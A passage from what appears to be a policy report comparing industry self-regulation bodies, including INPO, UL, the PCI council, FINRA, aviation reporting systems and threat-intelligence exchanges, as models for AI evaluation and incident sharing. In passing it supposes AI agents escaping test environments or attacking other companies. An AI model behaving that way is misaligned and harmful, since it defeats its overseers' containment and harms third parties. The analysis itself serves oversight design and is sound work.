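Responsible Care was an industry-controlled programme that brought in auditors. American nursing homes, by contrast, are a mixed market in which both charities and for-profit companies run homes. Families often find it hard to judge the care before a relative moves in.

Many researchers had compared the quality of for-profit and non-profit nursing homes. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) examined whether the presence of one kind affects the other. They found that as non-profits' market share rose, quality improved in for-profit homes and in nursing homes overall.

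They interpret this as a sign that non-profit status guides families who can't judge quality for themselves. An invented example shows how that could improve for-profit homes too. Suppose 100 families are looking for a home, and only 40 can recognise good care. If every home is for-profit, one that cuts corners risks losing those 40 but can still attract the other 60. Now a non-profit home opens, and 45 of the 60 choose it because they trust charities. The for-profit homes are left competing for 55 families, 40 of whom can recognise good care. A home that cuts corners risks losing those 40 and can now count on only the other 15, even though no family has become better at judging care.

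Another possible explanation is that charities open homes in towns where relatives visit more often and complain more readily, which would improve every home nearby. For-profit companies may also avoid places where families are demanding. Grabowski and Hirth tried to deal with this using instrumental variables, the same general method that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used for chemical plants. The method works only if the factors used to predict the non-profit share have no other connection with the quality of care.

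For-profit providers can also influence non-profit ones. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016) studied how nursing facilities classify patients for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, which pays more for some categories than for others. Non-profit facilities were less likely to place patients in the highest-paying categories, but both kinds of facility placed more patients in those categories where for-profits dominated the market. Non-profits may have copied their rivals or felt more financial pressure. Alternatively, patients in those areas may have needed more care, or for-profit companies may have moved to places with many high-paying cases.

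Together, the two studies suggest that the balance between types of owner matters, and that having a few non-profits isn't enough. In AI, one small non-profit evaluator might have little effect on a market full of commercial auditors, and might gradually start to behave like them.

Families choose nursing homes and want good care, so a home that earns their trust gains customers. AI developers, however, choose their own evaluators and may prefer a lenient one. A non-profit evaluator could raise standards at other evaluators only if the people who rely on evaluations had some power over the developer. For example, if hospitals refused to buy an AI system without a report from an evaluator they trusted, developers would have a reason to hire that evaluator, and commercial auditors would have a reason to match its standards.

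The comparison also concerns charities rather than customer-owned businesses, so it is more relevant to METR working alongside Faculty than to a developer consortium competing with either. Neither study examines whether a consortium's tests would hold down commercial auditors' fees.

### Everyday harm and rare disasters

These studies mostly measured things that happen every day, such as chemical releases from plants and patient care and billing in nursing homes. King and Lenox chose emissions over accidents partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. Even the accident studies counted events with one death or three people in hospital, which are far less severe than the Bhopal disaster.

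None of the studies measured safety spending either, and spending to reduce everyday harm can compete with spending to prevent disasters. Suppose a chemical company can afford either a better filter for its chimney or a backup cooling system for a tank of poisonous gas. The filter would reduce the next year's emissions figures. The cooling system might prevent one catastrophe in fifty years, but until then it would make no difference to the data. A company that cancelled the cooling system to pay for the filter would look safer in all of the pollution studies. An AI developer could likewise look safer by moving staff from containing its agents to correcting the errors that customers complain about.

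## Case histories: evaluation bodies in four other industries

Nuclear power companies in the United States have inspected one another's plants since 1980. King and Lenox contrasted this arrangement, which is backed by a government regulator, with Responsible Care. Product testing, payment cards and stockbroking divide the work differently between industry, commercial assessors and government.

### A club of reactor owners

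In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, on top of obeying a stricter regulator. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit. By the end of 1980 every US utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*

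The utilities had a strong common interest in one another's safety. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so another accident anywhere might have led the public to shut every reactor. The Price-Anderson Act added to the shared risk by making the whole industry pay once the damage from an accident exceeds a first layer of insurance. Oil and Gas Investor's *Oil Spill Liability Solution* credits this rule with INPO's creation.

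The fullest short account of how INPO works is in the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered whether oil companies could copy it. At the time, INPO inspected the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, each with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that one visit, and none of them could work for the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks on data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more on its report. On site, it watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO discouraged checklists because they encourage box-ticking.

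Each utility paid INPO according to how many reactors it owned. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. This was enough to match the industry's salaries, so INPO could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected. Government agencies often can't afford those salaries, and an AI consortium would probably have the same advantage over a public institute.

INPO's board consists mainly of utility chief executives. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO's founders first wanted directors from outside the industry but gave up the idea because utilities might not have accepted such a board as legitimate.

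### Secret grades

INPO originally sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book based partly on more than a hundred interviews, Rees writes that he read dozens of the reports and found them so tactful that he thought INPO was "pulling their punches". He says the chief executives who controlled INPO were nervous about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said discussions became more candid as a result.

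The chief executives still saw each other's results. Once a year INPO's president gathered them in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and one chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment". By 2010 about 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

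A low grade also cost a utility money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office, though they couldn't take copies, and NEIL charged less to insure sites with good grades. It also required policyholders to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight. As of 2011 no utility had tried to leave. One that did would have had few other insurers to choose from, since NEIL covers essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

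This arrangement gives the utilities candid information about one another but gives the public very little. If the share of top grades rises, an outsider can't tell whether the plants have become safer or the inspectors more lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough scepticism, and has asked whether industry funding compromises it. An AI consortium that copied INPO's secrecy might make its members more careful without giving outsiders a reason to believe they were.

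INPO built its reputation at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, and its president met the company's chief executive, but the problems continued. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

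Taylor and Wolak leave the shutdown order out of their account, which makes INPO look stronger than it was. More than two years of private pressure had not persuaded the company to change. The National Commission does say that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to act, so the private inspectors apparently helped the regulator find the problem, and the regulator's order made the company take their criticism seriously.

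### Did INPO make reactors safer?

David and colleagues followed 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991. They estimated how likely a running reactor was to shut down unexpectedly, allowing for how recently it had refuelled and how long its last outage had lasted. Most of these shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which strains equipment and can turn a small fault into a bigger one.

The risk fell significantly at 27 of the reactors between the years before the accident and 1986–91, and rose significantly at none. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Pressure on the worst performers, from other chief executives or from the NRC, would produce this pattern. Chance would also produce some of it, because the reactors that look worst in any period include a few that just had a bad run.

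Peach Bottom, the plant that made INPO famous, is an awkward case because neither of its two reactors in the study showed a statistically significant fall in risk over the whole period. However, the new managers had only a few years to make a difference before the data ended.

Reactors usually run better as their operators gain experience, though the gains tend to shrink after the first ten years. At these reactors most of the improvement came after 1985, when many were already in their second decade. David and colleagues therefore think it plausible that the reforms after Three Mile Island played a major role. They can't say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined within about a year, leaving no non-members to compare with, and the NRC began regulating more strictly at the same time. It ordered better control rooms and more training, inspected more often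 and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants shut for years.

Economists have often emphasized the role of the regulator, the NRC. David and colleagues credit "NRC-led efforts" in their abstract, and Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the Three Mile Island accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in NRC regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces any safety culture in the industry to the protest movements that opposed new plants. But the NRC's oversight also had gaps. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants, some of them years after the NRC had declared the issue resolved.

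Training is one of the few areas in any of these industries where safety investment itself is visible. Between 1979 and 1989 the nuclear industry's training staff grew eightfold, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. The number of working reactors rose by only 66 per cent over the decade, so utilities were putting far more effort into training for each reactor. Both INPO and the NRC had pushed them to expand training.

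Another rival explanation is that reactors became safer because safety became more profitable. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. Hausman suggests that owners ran and maintained their plants better because every hour of shutdown now cost them profit. That incentive depends on a regulator willing to close an unsafe plant. It also can't explain the improvement of the late 1980s, which came before the sales.

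Taylor and Wolak list two further causes. Ownership became more concentrated as the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2011, so experienced operators ran more of the plants. Some states had also begun to reward utilities for keeping their reactors running.

They worry that market prices could eventually make owners less careful. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatt-hours each hour at a running cost of $15 per megawatt-hour. At a typical price of $55, it earns $40,000 an hour above that cost. During shortages in Texas in 2011, the price reached $3,000, at which the same reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour. An owner who notices a suspicious valve on such a day has a strong reason to put off inspecting it until the next day. An AI developer that finds a problem just before a major release faces a similar temptation to delay.

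INPO probably improved safety, given how closely it watched the worst plants and how much its members had at stake. But it has always operated alongside the NRC, so its record can't show that an industry body would succeed alone.

Some of its methods would also be hard to copy. Most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a bad grade hurt a chief executive's pride without sending customers to a competitor. Oil companies compete with each other, as AI developers do, and the National Commission expected them to worry about exposing technology to competitors and breaking competition law. If engineers from OpenAI spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's systems, they would see many things that Anthropic wants to hide from them. The commission also insisted that the oil industry's lobbying group should not run a safety body, because the public would not believe a group with a record of opposing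 safety rules.

### Product testing with many laboratories

Fire insurers in the 1890s had to pay when bad wiring burned a building down. In 1894 an electrical engineer, William Merrill, used their money to start the laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It grew into a large non-profit funded mainly by fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

By the 1970s federal rules either required or implied that certain workplace equipment needed approval from UL or from Factory Mutual, whose laboratory also had its roots in insurance. Other laboratories said they lost business as a result. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath*, the Federal Trade Commission complained in 1976 and 1977 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which wrote the rules. A Baltimore laboratory called MET sued, settled in 1983 and then sued again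 because OSHA had not carried out the settlement. In December 1987 a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish.

OSHA's final rule, published in the Federal Register on 12 April 1988, removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and let any laboratory apply for recognition. Neither incumbent resisted the change. UL's representative had told a hearing, "We don't want to be singled out", and Factory Mutual's said that many other laboratories could do the work. OSHA gave both a head start by recognising them temporarily without an application. UL's temporary recognition lasted five years, according to a 1995 Federal Register notice.

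The rule required laboratories to inspect factories to make sure that later units matched the one they had tested, check how manufacturers used their labels and have a fair way to handle complaints. Laboratories also had to be completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors of the products they tested, so a testing body owned by AI developers would fail an equivalent rule. But a laboratory could be recognised for a single type of product, which let small specialists enter the market. An AI regulator could likewise recognise one evaluator for biology and another for cyberattacks.

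Competing laboratories could not weaken the written standards, because OSHA required them to test against recognised national standards, usually ones written in consultation with manufacturers, users and public authorities. A laboratory needed OSHA's approval to use anything else. *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), published by UL's competitor Intertek, notes that UL publishes many of these standards. A manufacturer that switched from UL to a competitor could therefore still have to meet a standard that UL had written.

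It is much less clear whether laboratories apply the standards as strictly as before. OSHA predicted in 1988 that workers would be just as safe, but it had no results to go on and said only that it might check approved products later. Intertek says that all recognised laboratories are equally capable of testing to a given standard, but it sells those tests, and a capable laboratory can still be lenient. New York's garages also applied the same legal test, yet they passed more cars where they had more competitors. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of product laboratories.

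Strictness matters most where the standard leaves room for judgement. OSHA distinguished ordinary testing, which follows a published method, from "experimental" testing of new products that existing methods don't fit. Experimental testing relies on engineers' decisions that haven't yet been written down. Most evaluations of advanced AI models are still experimental in this sense, so having one body write the standard and another do the testing would protect them less than it protects tests of fuel cans.

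In April 2024 UL's commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange. UL Standards & Engagement, the related non-profit that writes the standards, sold the shares but kept voting control. The non-profit could use that control to protect the quality of testing. It could also be tempted to write standards that bring its own company more business. It is too early to tell which matters more, and non-profit and for-profit laboratories had already been competing for decades before the listing.

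### Payment cards: passing the test and losing the data

In 2006 five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the security standard for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. The council also trains and approves the commercial firms that check whether large merchants and payment processors comply. The merchant chooses and pays the firm. The result goes to the merchant's bank and the card companies. If the merchant does not comply, the card companies can impose penalties through the bank.

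The council reviews samples of assessors' work. If a firm's reports are poor, the council can publicly list the firm as "in remediation", which warns potential clients, and can eventually withdraw its approval. This puts some limit on leniency, but reviewing a report is a much weaker check than the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because an assessor who overlooks an unprotected server can still write a good report about the others.

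Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed its assessment in 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been inside its systems, and later estimates put the number of stolen cards at about 130 million. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its tills.

Visa responded to the Heartland breach by removing the company from its list of compliant processors. A Visa executive said at about that time that no company had been found compliant at the moment of a breach. This may have been true, since a network can change the day after an annual assessment. But an investigator who already knows that thieves got in can usually find some requirement that the company missed. If the card companies treat every breach as proof that the victim had not complied, they can't count any breach as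 evidence against the standard, and they never have to ask whether compliance is enough to protect a company.

AI evaluations go out of date in the same way. A developer can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools soon after an evaluation, and the result then no longer describes the current system. An evaluation body would need to say in advance which changes require a new test, and to investigate failures without assuming that the developer broke the rules.

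The council also differs from a developer consortium because the card companies own it, but the firms under assessment are mostly merchants and processors. The owners want cardholders to trust their cards and don't pay for the merchants' security work, so they have less reason to keep the standard easy. The closest equivalent in AI would be a standards body owned by insurers or large customers.

### Brokers and the regulator's regulator

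The planned AI standards authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private non-profit formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members. FINRA is funded mainly by the firms it regulates, but they can't threaten to go elsewhere, because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join such a body, and FINRA is the only one.

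FINRA's own staff examine its member firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. Member firms elect some of the directors, and separate seats for small, medium and large firms give some protection to members with different interests. Directors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it.

FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can sanction FINRA itself. Even so, FINRA's power to expel members is still contentious, because a broker can hardly stay in business without membership. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

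The rules on outside directors partly reflect an earlier failure at NASD. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading shares on Nasdaq, a stock market owned by NASD, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which made trading expensive for investors. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD had not policed its dealers properly and had let them gain too much influence. It censured NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on oversight.

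NASD's members had a strong incentive to leave this pattern alone, and it was two outsiders who exposed it, using price data. Outsiders could not expose a similar problem in an AI consortium that kept its test results secret.

Outside directors and a government overseer do not guarantee success either. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate the financier Allen Stanford, despite several warnings that he was running a fraud. In 2004 the SEC itself began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission.

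### How the arrangements compare

| | Nuclear power: INPO | Workplace products: UL and competitors | Payment cards: PCI council | Brokerage: FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | INPO | Manufacturer, from recognised laboratories | Merchant, from approved firms | FINRA |
| Who pays | All utilities, by number of reactors | Manufacturer | Merchant | All member firms, through fees |
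| What outsiders see | Almost nothing | The safety mark, but rarely the test results | Little beyond whether a firm complies | Most penalties, but not routine examinations |
| Main sanction | Embarrassment and higher premiums | No approval, so employers can't use the product where the rules require it | Penalties through the merchant's bank | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Outside backstop | NRC | OSHA | Card companies; no dedicated government regulator | SEC |

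INPO and FINRA collect money from every company they oversee and send their own inspectors, so a company can't replace an inspector who reports problems. Manufacturers and merchants, by contrast, can switch to another approved laboratory or assessor. The evidence from Gujarat and New York suggests that this should make product laboratories and card assessors more prone to leniency, but no common measure exists to test this.

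INPO and FINRA have the opposite weakness. Each is the only body of its kind, so if its inspectors are lenient with everyone, no competitor will publish a harsher result. The main checks are the NRC for INPO and the SEC for FINRA, along with any outsiders who can get the data.

### Industry bodies that nobody copies

Famous cases are a biased sample, because the many industry bodies that hold meetings but achieve little get no attention. The INPO case is especially likely to mislead, because people who want to promote self-regulation look for successes.

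American electric utilities also produced one of the failures. They opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and relied on an industry group's voluntary plan to manage it. The Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants under INPO's admired inspection scheme. With coal ash, the authority had no regulator ready to shut it down, and a spill at one company did not threaten to close all the others.

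Another industry body declined for lack of interest. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, oil companies promised large sums for research into cleaning up spills, partly through the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation. The National Commission found that they soon neglected these promises, and that neither industry nor government was ready for the blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. INPO kept its funding even though the country had no further accident like Three Mile Island. Its budget grew from $44 million in 1985 to $99 million in 2010, slightly faster than inflation. The insurer's membership rule may have helped, because it gave utilities a reason to keep paying after their fear of an accident had faded.

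The Macondo blowout also led to a small market with both a non-profit and a commercial provider. Four of the largest oil companies committed $1 billion to the Marine Well Containment Company, a non-profit that would keep equipment ready to contain future blowouts. Any company drilling in the Gulf could join it or buy access. Helix Energy Solutions, a commercial contractor that had helped at Macondo, offered a smaller system for less money. Many independent oil companies found Helix's offer more attractive because they worried about the cost of the big companies' system and whether they would get access to it.

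This roughly fits the theory of mixed ownership, in that a for-profit provider served customers whom the consortium suited badly. But the National Commission found that both had designed their systems for a repeat of Macondo, that neither could have contained a spill like the one in 1979, when a rig collapsed on top of its well, and that neither had made clear what it would spend on research. The for-profit provider gave smaller oil companies a cheaper option, but it left the Gulf no better prepared for a different kind of accident.

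## Case histories and measurements: incident exchanges in aviation and cybersecurity

Incident exchanges rely mostly on what people choose to report, whereas inspectors can look for problems that a company would rather hide. American aviation has spent fifty years persuading pilots to report their own mistakes, and banks and security companies have warned one another about attackers for more than twenty. The cybersecurity exchanges also operate alongside a large commercial market in the same kind of information.

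### Why the regulator gave its reporting system to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

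The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started its own reporting programme in 1975. The airline pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that reprints the agency's chronology. The FAA soon reached a similar view. Its *NASA Reporting* explains that the agency's enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting a system it ran. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a new one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to run it. The system opened in April 1976.

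Reporters include their names when they send reports to NASA so that analysts can call them with questions. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the name, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that would reveal who was involved, and NASA may not provide it. Analysts merge reports of the same event and publish a selection in a database that anyone can search.

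If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the immunity spares the pilot a fine or suspension, but the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately and must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

Even this limited promise has needed defending. A NASA spokesperson for the system told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that James Dow of the FAA won strong immunity only after a "significant bureaucratic battle". In 1979 a later FAA head, Langhorne Bond, tried to cut the immunity back because he thought it interfered with enforcement. Pilots and a congressional subcommittee objected, and he settled for a compromise. Legislation also names NASA as the recipient of the reports, which presumably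 makes it harder for the FAA to move the job to a more compliant organisation.

Individuals can report to NASA's system without their employer's permission. That matters because the United crew's warning in 1974 never got beyond the company. If an AI exchange accepted reports only from developer companies, each company's managers and lawyers would decide which warnings to share. An engineer who saw an agent escape its test environment would have no protected way to tell engineers elsewhere.

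### What 2.3 million reports can prove

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 266 from air traffic controllers. That month it issued 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. Reports sent to NASA also contributed to the rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

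These figures show that people use the system, but not how safe flying is. Suppose pilots have 100 close calls in a year and report 20 per cent of them. If safety improves and trust grows, they might have 80 close calls the next year and report half, so the number of reports would double from 20 to 40 even though flying had become safer.

A fall in reports is equally hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which handles reports for smaller operators, received 210 in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that better weather and safer flying may explain part of the drop, but that people may also have become less willing to report. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

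### Pooling the airlines' data

Reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to write it up. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines reports with routine data from flight recorders and radar. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates it.

Each airline in ASIAS signs an agreement with MITRE and gives MITRE's analysts access to data without names. In return, it is among the first to receive their analyses and industry benchmarks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The airline still owns its data, and no other participant can see that data directly. Under the guiding principles of ASIAS, no one may use the information for punishment.

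Aircraft operators, labour groups, manufacturers and government agencies all have seats on the executive board that controls the exchange. The airlines therefore share residual control with their regulator, which places the exchange between a developer consortium and a public institute. Under a 2012 agreement, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, may request only information about specific airline accidents. The executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the information it receives.

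Airlines seem comfortable with these terms. MITRE counts 46 participating airlines, which account for over 99 per cent of US airline operations. It says the programme started with four, while ASIAS says seven. ASIAS's own history credits the programme with several improvements, including a new approach path at Denver in 2022, which took about a decade of work and reduced the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on neighbouring runways.

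It is hard to credit ASIAS with the broader improvement in airline safety, because in 2007, the year ASIAS began, an industry and government team reported an 83 per cent fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents.

### A collision that the data had foreshadowed

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compares several sources of data on earlier encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

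| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's public database, 1988–2024 | Close calls that people reported | Less than 0.1 |
| Airline pilots' reports, 2020–24 | Close calls that pilots reported | 1.5 |
| Radar, 2018–25 | Aircraft within 500 feet of each other, on two helicopter routes | 5.6 |
| Radar, 2021–24 | Aircraft within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

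The figures measure different things, and many of the encounters on radar were legal because the helicopter pilot had agreed to watch for the airplane and keep clear. But even the stricter radar count, which covered only two routes, was nearly four times the number of pilots' reports.

Radar data showed how often aircraft came close but couldn't explain why. The reports from pilots and controllers suggested reasons, describing helicopters flying too high, confusion around the runway where the jet was about to land, and the strain on a controller who handled airplanes and helicopters at once. All three problems featured in the NTSB's investigation, but nobody had combined the reports with the radar data in time.

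Routine monitoring had not singled out the airport, partly because the analysts combined all its traffic. Per 10,000 flights, its airplanes received 13.9 automatic instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision, compared with 21.7 nationally, which placed it 114th of 257 airports. A danger specific to helicopters could easily be missed in that average. FAA staff also reviewed 874 encounters that an automated system had flagged near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and classified none as a near collision. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that these reviews focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule.

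ASIAS also had a gap in its membership, because the Army did not take part even though military aircraft made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision warning. One operator changed its procedures after finding out. An exchange limited to leading AI developers could have the same gap, since a company such as Hugging Face may be the first to notice that another company's agent is attacking it.

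More reporting would not necessarily have prevented the accident either. After a near collision in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, and they repeated the proposal in later years without success. A former quality specialist at the control tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and immunity from a regulator does little to protect staff from that kind of pressure.

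Keeping the data away from enforcement also had a drawback. In an audit published in 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not give its own inspectors national trend information from ASIAS that could improve their oversight, HSToday reported. The inspector general also found no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. The FAA agreed to the recommended changes.

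### Banks that warn one another

Attackers who find a way into one bank often try it on others. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up information-sharing and analysis centres, and financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, the next year. It is a non-profit with a board drawn from its members. These now include thousands of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Dues rise with a firm's size, so a small credit union can afford to join the same exchange as a global bank.

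Members can submit warnings without revealing their names to other members. Each warning also has a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. Red warnings are only for the people who receive them directly. Recipients may share amber warnings with colleagues and clients who need them, green warnings with others in their community, and clear warnings with anyone. A bank can therefore warn others about a flaw in its software without revealing to attackers that it has noticed.

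The labels limit leaks but don't oblige anyone to report. A bank can pay its dues and read everyone else's warnings without reporting its own incidents, as the model by Gordon and colleagues would predict.

### Rivals who must contribute

Companies that sell security products have another reason not to share information about attackers, because it is part of what they sell. Several of them, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Symantec, nevertheless founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014, and it became an independent non-profit in 2017. Members exchange technical data about attacks through an automated system and compete on what their products do with it.

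A company must contribute a minimum amount of intelligence to remain a member. The alliance scores what each company submits, and other members can see who supplied it, though not which customer was attacked. A company that sends nothing useful risks losing its membership and facing some embarrassment in front of its competitors.

In the earlier example of two AI developers, withholding reports cut a developer's total cost from 16 to 14.5. Under a contribution rule, a developer that withholds would also lose its rival's reports, which would raise its cost to 19 and make sharing the cheaper choice.

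This depends on the exchange being able to tell which members are withholding information. Security companies see so many attacks every day that a member reporting none looks suspicious. An AI developer might have no serious incidents for six months, so a quota would penalise a careful company or encourage it to report trivial ones. A quota also can't force members to reveal their most valuable findings, since a company that knows of ten weaknesses could report five and withhold the worst five.

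### How little two paid feeds had in common

Commercial vendors sell information about attackers too, often as lists of internet addresses and files linked to attacks. Defenders can load these *indicators* into their security systems to block anything on the list. The leading vendors charge between $100,000 and $650,000 a year, and their licences normally forbid customers from sharing the data, so researchers had rarely been able to examine it.

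*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 420,173 indicators from two market-leading threat intelligence vendors, covering 2013 to 2018. The researchers had access because one of them was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both vendors. The vendors used different names for the same hacking groups, so the researchers matched the names with a public list and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. Even for these groups, only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. When an indicator did appear in both, the slower vendor listed it about a month later on average.

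The paid feeds also had almost nothing in common with four free ones, even though Bouwman and colleagues had deliberately made matches easier to find by comparing one month of free data with several months of paid data and treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. An earlier comparison, *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), had found serious limitations in a broad range of public and commercial feeds.

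A small overlap between two vendors' feeds could mean that both miss most attacks, even though a customer who buys both gets nearly twice as much information. Suppose each vendor lists 1,030 malicious addresses and 60 of them appear on both lists, or 3 per cent of the 2,000 addresses on the combined list. Each vendor then found only about 6 per cent of the addresses the other found. If they searched the same set of addresses independently, this suggests that each found about 6 per cent of all the malicious addresses in it. The true total would be roughly 17,700, and the two vendors together would have found 11 per cent of them.

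If one vendor watched European banks and the other watched Asian ones, they could have the same small overlap and still find nearly every address between them. The vendors in the study worked on the same broad topics and claimed to follow the same groups, which makes poor coverage more plausible. But they may have watched those groups from different places, so the overlap alone doesn't establish that they missed many addresses.

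The same uncertainty would arise if an AI consortium and a commercial red team tested one model and found different weaknesses. Developers should worry about how many weaknesses both had missed, though they might instead welcome the variety. Planting weaknesses in the model, as in Rahman's scheme, would give overseers a better estimate of how many were missed.

Customers of paid threat intelligence seldom seemed to check how many threats it covered. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used it and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. They preferred small, well-chosen feeds, and cost hardly mattered to them. The sample was small and drawn from organisations that had already decided to buy, so it doesn't show what smaller firms want. Still, the findings suggest that if a consortium rewards members for the number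 of warnings they submit, it could produce more warnings than members have time to read.

Bouwman told Dark Reading (*Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*) that this is "a market with asymmetric information". Defenders have responded in part by setting up their own suppliers, the sharing centres, as Hansmann's farmers did. Many now use both the centres and commercial vendors, because buying from a vendor is easier than getting competitors to share information.

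The ban on sharing paid data is probably the clearest way one kind of provider can weaken the other. If a bank learns of an attack from a vendor, its licence may stop it from warning the other members of its exchange. The more large banks rely on vendors, the less they can share, and small banks that can't afford a vendor lose the most. AI developers could avoid this by requiring that their contracts with commercial evaluators let them pass safety findings to the exchange.

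### Four thousand volunteers

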